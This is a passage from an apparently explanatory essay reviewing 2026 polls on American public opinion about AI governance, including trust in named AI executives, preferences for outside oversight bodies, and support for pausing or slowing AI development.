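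In a September poll of 2,051 adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans thought companies and government should both manage AI, and tended to doubt that companies alone would do so responsibly. Just before the midterm elections, Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) described another poll, in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all.

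### One person in charge

None of these polls included a single leader with the final say over an AI system as an answer option. The nearest option was the president, at 11% in the Fox News poll, but that question was about regulating AI, not running it.

Polls about individual executives are less direct evidence. CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine industry figures to act responsibly on AI. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports that a majority distrusted each of the nine, from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir. Dario Amodei was distrusted by 75%, and Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg by about 70% each.

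These figures suggest that a famous founder would not reassure the public, but they don't show whether people want a single leader. A person could distrust all nine and still want one leader of a different kind, such as a respected scientist, while someone who admires Altman could still want a board that can dismiss him. A conjoint experiment could separate opinions of the leader from opinions of the arrangement by describing different leaders and varying whether anybody can remove them.

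### Opinions about institutions that do not exist

Most people have never seen an international AI agency or a public committee with the power to stop a training run, so they may have no real opinion of such bodies until pollsters ask for one. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of earlier research, gives this doubt some support. It finds that many people in the United States and Britain hold mixed or even inconsistent views.

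Just Capital, a group that advises companies on earning public trust, surveyed 1,000 adults in August 2026. Its *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* found no consensus on who should monitor AI safety. Of those surveyed, 23% chose a federal agency like the one that approves medicines, 18% chose an industry coalition, 13% chose an international board of experts and 20% were unsure.

But the objection is stronger against rankings of particular institutions than against people's wish for outside checks. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Three Fathom surveys since 2024 found the same order of trust, with experts first and elected officials last. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the preference for safety was about equally strong for work, policing and war.

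People can dislike the idea of a company checking its own work without having seen an AI regulator, but they probably need more information to choose between an agency and an expert committee, or to say who should appoint its members. Lundgren and Tallberg describe preferences as stable enough to guide a choice but sensitive to context and information. They expect views on AI to change with experience, as views on nuclear power have changed after accidents. To get a better guide to public preferences, a government could bring together a random group of citizens, let them question experts for several days and then ask them to compare detailed designs.

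Existing polls are more useful for judging whether the invented company should wait than for judging who should decide. In Just Capital's survey, 72% of adults supported pausing or slowing AI development to allow more careful evaluation of each release. Only 33% thought that more competition from Chinese models would be a major problem if development paused. But the question was about releases, and the executives want to use their model inside the company, out of public view.
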